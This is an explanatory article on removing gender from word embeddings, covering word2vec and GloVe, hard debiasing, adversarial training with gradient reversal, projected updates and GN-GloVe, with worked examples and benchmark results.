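# Adversarial removal of a protected attribute from word embeddings while preserving meaning

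## What does it mean to remove an attribute from a word embedding?

A word embedding is a vector, usually a list of a few hundred numbers, that represents a word. "Embedding" can also mean the whole table of vectors. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors. Software for search, translation or document sorting can work with these vectors instead of the words themselves. The vectors also capture associations that are not part of a word's definition. In well-known English embeddings, for example, *nurse* is closer to *she* than to *he*.

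Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning a property that the vectors should not reveal, like race or political party. Removing it means changing the vectors so they no longer reveal it, while keeping their semantic content, which is what they encode about a word's meaning and use apart from the attribute. One family of methods does this with two neural networks. The first alters the vectors, and the second, called the adversary, learns to predict the attribute from them. The first is trained to make those predictions fail. Researchers ran most of the founding experiments between 2018 and 2022, mostly on gender. Hard debiasing, the older and simpler method they used as a baseline, shows that "removal" can mean several different things.

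### How context becomes a vector

Two methods produced most of the vectors in this literature. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the models now known as word2vec. The skip-gram version slides a window along the text and adjusts each word's vector so that it better predicts the neighbouring words. Every word has two vectors, an input vector v and an output vector v′, and the model sets the probability of finding word *o* near word *i* to

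p(o | i) = exp(v′ₒ · vᵢ) / Σ exp(v′ · vᵢ), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Training raises the average logarithm of this probability over all the neighbours in the text. The sum over the vocabulary is slow to compute when there are up to ten million words, so *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with negative sampling, in which the model learns to distinguish a real neighbour from a few randomly drawn words. With either method, a word's vector summarises the contexts in which the word appears. Two words with the same neighbours need high dot products with the same output vectors, so training moves their own vectors closer together.

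*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) reaches a similar result from counts of how often words occur near each other. In a corpus of six billion tokens, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, while *gas* was only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was close to 1 for *water* and *fashion*, which do not distinguish ice from steam. To capture these ratios, GloVe fits the vectors so that the dot product of a word and a context word, plus a constant for each, is close to the logarithm of the number of times they occur together, and it gives rare pairs less weight. Since logarithms turn ratios into differences, the vector *ice* − *steam* roughly represents being solid rather than gaseous.

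The same algebra applies to pronouns. For any context word *c*, and up to a constant that is the same for every *c*,

(he − she) · c ≈ log( P(c | he) / P(c | she) ).

A word that appears disproportionately often near *she* gets a vector that reflects that association. Training cannot distinguish a stereotype from a fact about meaning, because both appear in the data only as co-occurrence counts.

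Researchers compare word vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They also solve analogies by arithmetic. For example, the nearest word to *king* − *man* + *woman* is *queen*, when the search excludes the three words in the question. Because of this exclusion, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" can never return *doctor*, even when *doctor* is the nearest word, so a single odd analogy is weak evidence of bias.

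### Definitional and stereotyped words

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found stronger evidence in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by ranking a whole list of occupations from *she* to *he*, using 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* ranked near the *she* end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* near the *he* end. The ranking correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. It also correlated at 0.81 with the ranking from GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl, so it was not specific to one corpus or algorithm.

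The vector for *nurse* leans female because of all the contexts that *nurse* shares with words about women, not because of how often particular pairs of words occur together. The phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mark the exception. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found that GloVe vectors reproduce a wide range of the associations that psychologists measure in people. Some of these are prejudices, while others, they noted, just reflect the actual distribution of men and women across careers.

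Most methods aim to remove gender from stereotyped words and keep it in definitional ones. A stereotyped word, such as *nurse*, is neutral by definition but is associated with one gender in the training text. A definitional word, such as *mother* or *waiter*, has gender in its definition, so removing gender would make its vector worse.

Gender-specific words are hard to separate cleanly from neutral ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words out of about 26,000, then trained a linear classifier to extend the list to a vocabulary of three million, which gave 6,449. The classifier was about 95% accurate with both classes weighted equally, but its F-score, which penalizes mistakes on the rare class, was only 0.63. Some words have no right label because they have more than one sense. *Nursing* gets a single vector, although it is neutral as a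 profession and gender-specific when it means nursing a baby.

### Hard debiasing

Bolukbasi and colleagues began by estimating a gender direction. A single difference such as *he* − *she* gives only a rough estimate, because individual pairs are noisy (*man* is also a verb and an exclamation). They therefore took ten pairs, including *she*/*he*, *daughter*/*son* and *Mary*/*John*, and used principal component analysis to find the direction g, of length 1, that best accounts for all ten differences. This direction does not capture all of gender. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) repeated the analysis in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* and found that the first component accounted for about 48% of the variation among the gender pairs, and that it took ten components to pass 93%.

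The next step, neutralizing, subtracts from every gender-neutral word its component along g and stretches the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖.

Suppose the gender direction in a two-dimensional embedding is g = (0, 1), with male as positive, and *nurse* = (0.8, −0.6). The component of *nurse* along g is −0.6. Subtracting it leaves (0.8, 0), which has length 0.8, and rescaling to unit length gives (1, 0). The cosine between *nurse* and g has gone from −0.6 to 0.

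Neutralizing *nurse* does not necessarily make it equally distant from both words in every gendered pair. Suppose *grandmother* = (0.6, −0.8) and *grandfather* = (0.8, 0.6). The neutralized *nurse* has a dot product of 0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second. A further step, equalizing, gives both words in the pair the same component outside the gender direction, here the average 0.7, and places them symmetrically along g, at (0.7, −0.71) and (0.7, 0.71). *Nurse* then has a dot product of 0.7 with each, and the two words still differ, but only in gender.

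Sometimes a pair of gendered words should differ in more than gender. One can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it, and equalizing the two words removes that distinction. For such cases, the 2016 paper also offered a softer version that balances reducing bias against staying close to the original vectors, but it removed less bias.

Hard debiasing did well on the tests of the time. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 automatically generated *she*/*he* analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. The female counterpart of *doctor* was *nurse* in the original vectors and *physician* in the debiased ones. Scores on standard benchmarks of meaning hardly changed, going from 62.3 to 62.4 on one similarity test and from 54.5 to 54.1 on another, and staying at 57.0 on analogies.

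Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, raised two objections to the method. It relies on a classifier to sort words into gendered and neutral, so the classifier's mistakes carry over into the vectors. It also removes all gender information from the neutral words, and some fields, such as medicine and social science, need that information.

The 2016 paper had already raised a different problem, that words which are not gendered by definition can still be similar to each other partly because of gender. In the original vectors, *receptionist* is much closer to *softball* than to *football*, and the paper attributed 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to gender. After debiasing, *receptionist* dropped down the list of words nearest to *softball*. The paper had no ground truth for scoring such indirect associations, so it presented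 the change only as a promising example. How much of this indirect association a method must remove depends on the goal.

### Three goals

For each word in a set of neutral words, let x be its vector and let z indicate whether the word leans female or male in the original text. Removing gender could mean any of the following.

- **Zero projection.** g · x = 0 for every word in the set.
- **Linear guarding.** No linear classifier can recover z from x. Such a classifier computes a score a · x + b and turns it into a probability. The goal holds if no choice of a and b achieves a lower average log loss (the standard penalty for wrong probabilities) than ignoring x and always stating the base rate.
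- **Independence.** The vectors have the same distribution for both values of z, so that no classifier of any form can do better than the base rate.

Hard debiasing achieves zero projection by construction, but a linear classifier may still succeed. Suppose the example has a third coordinate, where *nurse* and *receptionist* have +0.5 and *captain* and *architect* have −0.5, perhaps because it reflects talk of caring and appointments. Even if all four words have a projection of exactly zero on g, the sign of this coordinate sorts them perfectly. Real vectors have some 299 other dimensions in which this can happen, and Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) noted in their review of the field, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, that it does.

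Linear guarding prevents a linear classifier from using any of those directions to predict the attribute. It holds exactly when the female-leaning and male-leaning words have the same average vector. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so within each group the average loss is at least the loss at the group's average score. If the two groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, and a classifier that gives every word that score does at least as well. If the average vectors differ, then starting from the best classifier of that kind, a small change in the weights along the difference lowers the loss.

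Linear guarding is stronger than zero projection in the sense that it leaves a linear classifier no information about the attribute along any direction, not just along g. It does not force each word's projection on g to be zero. It requires only that the projections have the same average in both groups along every direction, including g.

Independence implies linear guarding, since identical distributions have identical averages. The reverse fails. Put two female-leaning words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two male-leaning ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so a linear classifier gains nothing in log loss. But multiply the two coordinates and the answer is +1 for every female-leaning word and −1 for every male-leaning one. A small neural network can learn that rule easily. (The same four points explain why the definition uses loss and not accuracy: a straight line that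 cuts off one corner gets three of the four right.)

Strict independence is impossible for a fixed vocabulary in which each word has its own vector, because a lookup table from vectors to words would always recover z. A workable definition covers only words that the classifier has not seen, so experimenters train it on some words and test it on others.

The stronger goals also conflict with preserving semantic content, whereas zero projection mostly does not. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to preserve, among other properties, the associations among fashion-related words and among football-related words. If nearly all the fashion words lean female, belonging to that cluster predicts z, and a method that achieves independence has to break up the cluster or hide it.

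### Four measures

Experimenters have mostly relied on four measures that test none of these goals in full.

SemBias tests whether the direction *he* − *she* still picks out the right kind of word pair. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues built 440 items, each with four pairs: a definitional one such as *waiter*/*waitress*, a stereotyped one such as *doctor*/*nurse*, and two with no gender relation, such as *dog*/*cat*. The embedding's choice is the pair whose difference has the highest cosine with *he* − *she*, a scoring rule set out in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019). A good embedding chooses the definitional pair often and the stereotyped pair rarely. Plain GloVe chose the definitional pair 80.2% of the time and the stereotyped pair 10.9% of the time. After hard debiasing, the figures were 84.1% and 6.4%. Forty of the items use two definitional pairs that Zhao,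 Zhou and colleagues left out of the seed words for training their own method. On these items, plain GloVe chose the definitional pair 57.5% of the time, but GloVe after hard debiasing chose it only 25% of the time, no better than chance. This is likely because hard debiasing neutralizes gendered words missing from its list, as its critics have said.

WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, comes from Caliskan and colleagues, who adapted it from a psychological test that times people's responses. It needs two sets of target words, say X = *programmer*, *engineer* and Y = *nurse*, *teacher*, and two sets of attribute words, say A = *he*, *man* and B = *she*, *woman*. For each target word w,

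s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with A) − (average cosine of w with B),

and the test statistic is the sum of s over X minus the sum over Y. Zero means no difference in association. The original collection has ten such tests, covering more than gender. The choice of words matters a great deal. If A and B consist of pairs that hard debiasing has equalized, and the targets are words that it has neutralized, the score is zero by construction. WEAT is more informative with words that the method did not touch directly, such as first names.

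Word-similarity tests check how well the embeddings preserve meaning. People rate how similar the words in each pair are, the experimenter computes the cosine between the embeddings of the same words, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the ratings and the cosines. A score of 1, which papers often print as 100, means that both rank the pairs in the same order.

WinoBias measures gender bias in working coreference systems, which have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, such as "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous." In the pro-stereotypical half, the pronoun matches the majority gender of the correct occupation in US labour statistics, and in the anti-stereotypical half it does not. The WinoBias gap is the difference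 between a system's F1 scores on the two halves, where F1 combines precision and recall. Three different kinds of system had an average gap of 21.1 points. In a later comparison by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, a neural system had a gap of 30.2 points with GloVe vectors and 15.7 with hard-debiased ones. The vectors are only one source of that gap. Changing them does not alter the neural system's training text, in which over 80% of the entities referred to by a gendered pronoun were male.

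## How does training against an adversary remove information?

Hard debiasing removes one direction, which the user has to estimate beforehand. In adversarial training, a network called the adversary learns to predict the protected attribute and can use any pattern in the vectors to do so. The adversary's loss then determines how the weights change in a second network, the encoder.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to help a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as reviews of one type of product, work on another kind. The network learned features from which a second classifier could not tell the two kinds of data apart. Researchers who wanted to remove gender or race kept this design but changed what the second classifier predicts.

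### Two networks and one objective

Let x be a word's original vector and h the new vector that the encoder computes from it. A task network uses h to predict y, a target that stands for the semantic content worth keeping. This could be the original vector itself, or the missing word in an analogy. The adversary uses the same h to predict z, the protected attribute. If L_task and L_adv are the average losses of the two predictions, training looks for

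min (encoder, task network) max (adversary) of L_task − λ · L_adv.

Only L_adv depends on the adversary's weights, and it has a minus sign, so the adversary maximises the expression by minimising its own prediction error. The encoder can lower the expression by improving the task prediction or by worsening the adversary's. Without the task term, the encoder could defeat any adversary by giving every word the same vector, which would preserve no meaning. The weight λ sets how much extra task loss is acceptable for a given rise in the adversary's loss.

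*Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) used this objective in particle physics, where a classifier's output should not depend on experimental conditions that physicists know only roughly. In each round of training, the adversary first takes K steps that reduce its loss while the classifier stays fixed. The classifier then takes one step that reduces the whole expression while the adversary stays fixed. A larger K keeps the adversary closer to the best possible predictor but requires more computation.

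Both terms can reach their best values together only if the target is unrelated to the attribute. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) give beards and gender as a case where they can't, because a representation that predicts beards well also predicts gender. Word vectors usually have the same conflict, as with the fashion words. Past some point, reducing leakage makes the task prediction worse, and λ determines where training settles.

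### Why failure should mean independence

Suppose half the words lean female. An adversary that ignores h and always gives a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. In general, the loss from always stating the base rates is the entropy of the attribute,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z).

For a fixed encoder, the log loss is lowest when the adversary outputs the true probability p(z | h) for every h. Louppe and colleagues showed that its loss is then the conditional entropy H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once h is known. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information,

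I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

which is never negative, and is zero only when Z and h are independent. So if even the best possible adversary has a loss of H(Z), no combination of the coordinates of h carries any information about the attribute. That is independence, the strongest of the three goals.

For example, suppose h is a single number that is positive for 80% of the female-leaning words and negative for 80% of the male-leaning ones, and its size adds no information about gender. The best adversary outputs 0.8 when h is positive and 0.2 when it is negative, and its loss is about 0.50. The information h carries about gender is the difference between ln 2 (0.693) and this loss, or about 0.19. If the encoder changes h so that it is positive for half of each group, the best output is 0.5 again and the loss returns to 0.693.

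The argument assumes an optimal adversary. A real adversary's loss is at least H(Z | h) and usually higher, so H(Z) minus that loss is only a lower bound on the information about Z in h, as *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) proves. A loss of 0.693 can mean either that the information is gone or that this adversary failed to detect it. In the earlier example, where the four words can be sorted only by the product of their coordinates, a linear adversary cannot get below 0.693, but a small neural network can.

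Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give a weaker guarantee when the adversary is more limited. If it is a linear regression, its failure shows only that no linear relationship remains. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, ran into this problem when they removed party leaning from word vectors. They trained against a one-layer adversary, but a four-layer network still predicted party leaning as well from the new vectors as from the originals.

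The argument also requires enough data, because it is about probability distributions, while the adversary learns from a finite list of labelled words. When each vector has 300 coordinates, a flexible adversary can memorise a list of a few thousand words without learning anything that applies to other words. The encoder then removes patterns that occur only in that list, and patterns that hold more generally may remain.

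Finally, training has to reach the solution. Zhang and colleagues proved that if both networks converge, the adversary gains nothing from its input. Their proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the other network's, and they acknowledged that most neural networks do not satisfy this. Louppe and colleagues noted that nobody had proved convergence for an adversary that takes only finitely many steps per round. These gaps matter in practice, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that newly trained attackers could recover attributes after the adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance.

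### Reversing the gradient

A neural network learns by computing the gradient of its loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, and then moving every weight a small step against it. Ordinary training would move the encoder's weights θ so as to reduce both losses. Here they must reduce one and increase the other:

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ · ∂L_adv/∂θ),

where μ is the step size. Ganin and colleagues obtained this update from standard software by putting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. While the network computes its predictions, the layer passes h on unchanged. While the program works backwards from the losses to compute gradients, the layer flips the sign of whatever passes through it, and in most later versions also multiplies it by λ. The adversary comes after the layer and so learns normally. The encoder comes before it and receives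 the reversed signal. A single pass updates all the networks, with no need to alternate.

A model with two numbers, a and u, shows how the reversal layer works. The encoder gives every female-leaning word the value h = a and every male-leaning word the value h = −a. The adversary computes its probability of "female" as σ(u · h), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. Its loss is then ln(1 + e^(−ua)) for every word. At a = 1 and u = 1, the loss is 0.313 and its derivative with respect to each number is −0.269. With a step size of 0.1, the adversary raises u to 1.027. Without the reversal layer, the encoder would also raise a to 1.027, making the groups easier to separate. With the layer and λ = 1, the encoder lowers a to 0.973 instead.

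The encoder should ideally stop at a = 0, where all the words look alike. But while u is positive, lowering a below zero raises the adversary's loss further, because the adversary is then wrong about every word. The adversary responds by lowering u until it is negative, the encoder starts raising a, and the cycle repeats. With infinitely small steps, a² + u² stays constant, so the point (a, u) moves around a circle. With finite steps, when both networks update at once, a² + u² grows slightly with each update and the point spirals outwards.

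Roy and Boddeti also observed this circling in a linear game. For full-sized networks, Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022) proved in *Domain Adversarial Training* that gradient descent with a reversal layer can lose its guarantee of convergence unless the step size stays below a bound. They replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta solvers, which take several gradient measurements per step, and improved results on the target data by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations. A large λ also makes training unstable. When Elazar and Goldberg raised it above 5 for an encoder of tweets, accuracy on the main task never rose above 50%, the chance level.

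Researchers still use the layer. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) attaches one to RoBERTa, a language model whose word vectors depend on context. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used it in training a model to score synthetic job applicants from their biographies. They encoded the biographies with nine embedding models, including GloVe. Adversarial training made the scores fairer mainly when the biographies still contained names and pronouns. When these were removed, it helped less, even though a separate classifier could still predict gender with 75–80% accuracy. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys concluded that adversarial training complements cleaning the text but does not replace it.

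### Aiming for a uniform output

The circling starts because the encoder gains from an adversary that is confidently wrong, and a confidently wrong prediction still depends on the attribute. Anyone who reversed it would have the right answer. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, gave the encoder a different goal, which is to make the adversary's output uniform over the possible answers. With two groups, if the adversary gives a probability of q to one of them, the encoder minimises

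−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.5. The adversary still learns from the true labels, and the two networks take turns.

In the two-number model, this loss has a slope of ½u · tanh(ua/2) with respect to a. The slope is zero at a = 0 and pushes a towards zero from either side. With small steps, a shrinks to zero and stays there, even if the adversary's weight u does not return to zero.

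Roy and Boddeti proposed a similar method that maximises the entropy of the adversary's output, and gave a second reason for it. Suppose an attribute has three values, the first is correct, and the adversary outputs either (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) or (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The log loss is the same for both, because it depends only on the probability of the correct value, but only the uneven output carries information about the attribute. The encoder's new loss also does not use attribute labels, so the encoder can learn from examples without them.

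The entropy version did better in their experiments. On a small set of German credit records, an attacker predicted gender with 80.2% accuracy after plain minimax training, about the same as from the original data, and with 72.7% accuracy after entropy training. On photographs of faces, where the attribute was the direction of the light, the attacker's accuracy fell from 57% to 40%, with no change in how well the system recognised people. Results on images and financial records are indirect evidence about words, but Webson and colleagues used a loss of this kind on word vectors, and *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) continues the approach.

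An optimal adversary can assign equal probability to both groups for every word only when the groups are the same size. If 70% of the words lean male, it outputs 0.7 when a vector is uninformative. Removing the attribute still minimizes the encoder's loss. That loss is convex in the adversary's output q, and an optimal adversary's outputs must average 0.7 over all the words, so the average loss is lowest when the output for every word is exactly 0.7.

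### The projected update

Zhang and colleagues started from another weakness of plain gradient reversal. A step can help the adversary even though the update includes a term against it, because the task gradient may point the other way and be larger. Their main network, which they called the predictor, has weights W, a prediction loss L_P and an adversary with loss L_A. At each step, W moves against

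∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α ∇L_A,

where all the gradients are with respect to W, and proj(∇L_P) is the component of ∇L_P along ∇L_A.

The first term is the ordinary gradient of the task, and moving against it makes the predictions more accurate. Subtracting the projection removes the part of that movement that would change the adversary's loss, so learning the task can't help the adversary, at least for small steps. The last term moves W in the direction that increases the adversary's loss, with strength α. Without it, no part of the update would push the adversary's loss up, and random noise in training would probably help the adversary.

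Suppose there are two weights, with ∇L_P = (3, 4), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the update is (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4). Moving against it lowers the first weight, which lowers the adversary's loss. The projection of (3, 4) onto (1, 0) is (3, 0), so the full formula gives (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4). Moving against this raises the first weight, which raises the adversary's loss. However, the task loss falls more slowly with the projection, by about 13 per unit of step size instead of 22.

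This adversary receives the predictor's final output rather than an intermediate vector. If it fails in the sense described above, the predictions are independent of the attribute, which is called demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the correct answer, the goal is instead equality of odds, which requires the predictions to be independent of the attribute only among cases with the same correct answer.

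### What the negative weight does

A small artificial data set shows what demographic parity can require. The protected variable r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v equals r plus random noise, and u and w are two separate noisy measurements of v. All the noise terms are normal with variance 1. The model receives r and u and must predict whether w is positive.

A plain logistic regression learned a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r, which the logistic function turns into a probability. The equal weights make sense, since the best estimate of v from the two inputs is their average. But the score depends heavily on the protected variable r, averaging 0 when r = 0 and 1.4 when r = 1. Deleting r from the inputs would not remove this dependence, because u is one unit higher on average when r = 1.

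With the adversary, the model learned roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, or 0.6(u − r) + 0.6. Since u is r plus two noise terms, u − r is only noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 whichever value r takes. The negative weight on r cancels the part of r that reaches the model through u, so the scores have the same distribution in both groups, with an average of 0.6. A model without access to r could not make this correction.

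For two cases with the same measurement, u = 1, the plain model gives probabilities of 0.67 when r = 0 and 0.80 when r = 1. The debiased model gives 0.77 and 0.65, reversing the order. In these data, w is positive in 50% of the cases with r = 0 and 76% of those with r = 1, but the debiased model cannot use that difference. Whether it should be able to depends on whether r's effect on v is a legitimate reason to predict differently, which mathematics cannot determine.

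### The analogy experiment

The same 2018 paper includes an early attempt to apply adversarial training to word embeddings. Zhang and colleagues took vectors trained on Wikipedia and a standard collection of analogies. For an analogy "x₁ is to x₂ as x₃ is to what?", their model computes the usual v = x₂ + x₃ − x₁ and outputs

ŷ = v − (w · v) w,

where the vector w is all it has to learn. If w had length 1, this would remove exactly the component of v along w, much as hard debiasing removes the component along the gender direction g. The protected attribute was the correct answer's component along g, a single direction that they estimated from ten word pairs by the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The adversary was a linear function of ŷ.

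Without the adversary, training produced a w nearly perpendicular to the gender direction g, with w · g = 0.08 and a length of 0.82. With the adversary, w · g rose to 0.55 and the length to 0.96. The adversary's gradients turned w towards g, as intended, although the model itself never received g. But the angle between w and g was still about 55 degrees, and the transformation removes only 0.55², or about 30%, of the gender component of a vector that lies along g.

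The completions of "he is to she as doctor is to what?" did change. The original top five were *nurse*, *nanny*, *fiancée*, *maid* and *fiancé*, followed closely by *mother* and *woman*. After training, they were *nurse*, *obstetrician*, *pediatrician*, *dentist* and *surgeon*. *Nurse* stayed first because it was the nearest word to *doctor* in these vectors, and the paper notes that no amount of debiasing would change this. The model also still completed "man is to woman as he is to what?" with *she*. It may have kept this completion only because the removal was partial, since *he* and *she* differ mostly in gender.

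This evidence is thin because the paper prints the completions for only one analogy and gives no accuracy score for the whole collection. It also leaves open whether the debiased vectors would be useful for more complex tasks. The experiment trained a transformation of the analogy's result and left the stored vectors unchanged, so a program that loads the original table still gets all the original associations. Later methods produce a new vector for each word, and some move gender into a reserved dimension.

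### Keeping the training stable

Zhang and colleagues described the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", and warned that training diverges quickly with the wrong settings. They had the most trouble with census data, where a model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year while satisfying equality of odds between women and men. Training kept settling on poor solutions that were closer to demographic parity. It worked once they let α, the weight on opposing the adversary, grow as the square root of the number of steps while the predictor's step size shrank in inverse proportion to that number. This strengthened the push against the adversary relative to the task, while the size of the updates still tended to zero.

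With that schedule, accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. The share of high earners that the model missed stayed at 45% for women and rose from 37% to 43% for men, so the gap narrowed only because the model missed more high-earning men.

Schedules of this kind are found by trial and error, and they have not solved the problem. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) still list unstable optimisation and incomplete removal as the weaknesses of adversarial methods. They replace the adversary with a direct penalty on statistical dependence between the new vector and the attribute.

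## How can gender be confined to a single dimension?

GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, collects gender in one coordinate of a word's vector without training an adversary. It trains new vectors on the original text and adds two terms to GloVe's usual loss. Users can delete the gender coordinate or keep it if they need the information, as a medical researcher might. Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022) later applied the idea to existing vectors in *Iterative Adversarial Removal of Gender Bias in Pretrained Word Embeddings*, using a series of adversaries to remove gender from the other coordinates.

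### GN-GloVe's three loss terms

Write each vector as w = (m, t), where t is the reserved coordinate and m contains all the others. GN-GloVe minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E.

J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. The other two terms need lists of masculine, feminine and neutral words, which Zhao and colleagues based on definitions in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. J_D separates masculine from feminine words along the reserved coordinate:

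J_D = −| Σ t (masculine words) − Σ t (feminine words) |.

The loss falls as the two sums move further apart. It could fall without limit, but training keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1, so the two groups move towards opposite ends of that range. A version with fixed targets of 1 and −1 gave similar benchmark scores.

J_E applies to the neutral words:

J_E = Σ (v · m)² (neutral words).

Here v is the gender direction within m. It is the average of differences such as m(he) − m(she), and the program re-estimates it at the start of each pass through the data. J_E is lowest when every neutral word is perpendicular to v.

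No term sets a target for t in a neutral word such as *nurse*. The co-occurrence counts determine it. GloVe makes (he − she) · nurse roughly equal to the logarithm of how much more often *nurse* appears near *he* than near *she*, ignoring constants and the distinction between a word's two vectors. In GN-GloVe, this dot product has two parts:

(m(he) − m(she)) · m(nurse) + (t(he) − t(she)) · t(nurse).

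J_E keeps the first part near zero, and J_D brings t(he) − t(she) close to 2. If *nurse* is twice as likely to appear near *she* as near *he*, the logarithm is −0.69, so t(nurse) must be about −0.35. The stereotype moves into the reserved coordinate even though nobody labelled *nurse* as feminine. Zhao and colleagues saw this in their plots, where *doctor* and *housekeeper* lean toward different genders on t. The coordinate therefore mixes stereotyped gender with definitional gender, and deleting it removes both.

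### What GN-GloVe achieved

The average projection of occupation words on *he* − *she* fell 35%, from 0.080 in plain GloVe to 0.052 in GN-GloVe. Hard debiasing reduced it further, to 0.019, but GN-GloVe was better at keeping definitional gender. On SemBias, GN-GloVe chose the definitional pair 97.7% of the time. On the forty items with held-out pairs, it did so 75% of the time, compared with 25% for hard debiasing. Its scores rose on five of six word-similarity tests, while its accuracy on two sets of analogies fell by about two points.

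The WinoBias gap in coreference also narrowed. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated this test in *Double-Hard Debias* with the GN-GloVe vectors the original team released, and got rather different numbers.

| Vectors | WinoBias gap, 2018 test | WinoBias gap, 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| GN-GloVe without the reserved coordinate | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 15.7 | 19.7 |

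GN-GloVe narrowed the gap in both tests, and deleting the coordinate narrowed it further. Hard debiasing did better than GN-GloVe in only one of the tests, even though both teams trained the same kind of coreference system on the same text. A difference of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Deleting the coordinate does not remove gender from the rest of the vector. J_E blocks only the direction v, and only for neutral words. No term removes the difference between m(he) and m(she), and v is an average of such differences. Wang and colleagues deleted the coordinate, took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the words' original lean 99.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% after hard debiasing. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and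 Goldberg (2019) trained a classifier on GN-GloVe vectors that recovered the original lean of unseen words with 96.5% accuracy.

The association of maths words with male names and arts words with female names was stronger in GN-GloVe than in plain GloVe. Its effect size on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) was 0.55 in plain GloVe, which was not statistically significant, and 1.21 in GN-GloVe. Deleting the reserved coordinate raised it to 1.43.

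### Is gender one direction?

The idea of a reserved dimension is older than GN-GloVe. *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016) introduced *Densifier*, which rotates existing word vectors so that a few coordinates hold a property such as sentiment or concreteness. The rotation changes the coordinates but preserves all distances and angles between words, so it loses no information.

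Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found a formula for a rotation of this kind. It looks for a vector q of length 1 that makes

Σ (q · (x − y))² (pairs with different labels) − Σ (q · (x − y))² (pairs with the same label)

as large as possible, with a weight on each sum. The solution is the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the differences x − y, so it needs no training rounds. After the rotation, q is the first coordinate.

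Deleting that coordinate has the same effect on similarities as subtracting every word's component along q. This is hard debiasing with a different estimate of the gender direction and no exemption for definitional words. Dufter and Schütze wrote that it removes "parts of gender information". The cosine of *maestro* with *man* fell from 0.30 to 0.28 and with *woman* rose from 0.12 to 0.20, so the difference shrank by more than half. But *lawyer* ended up closer to *woman* (0.27) than to *man* (0.16).

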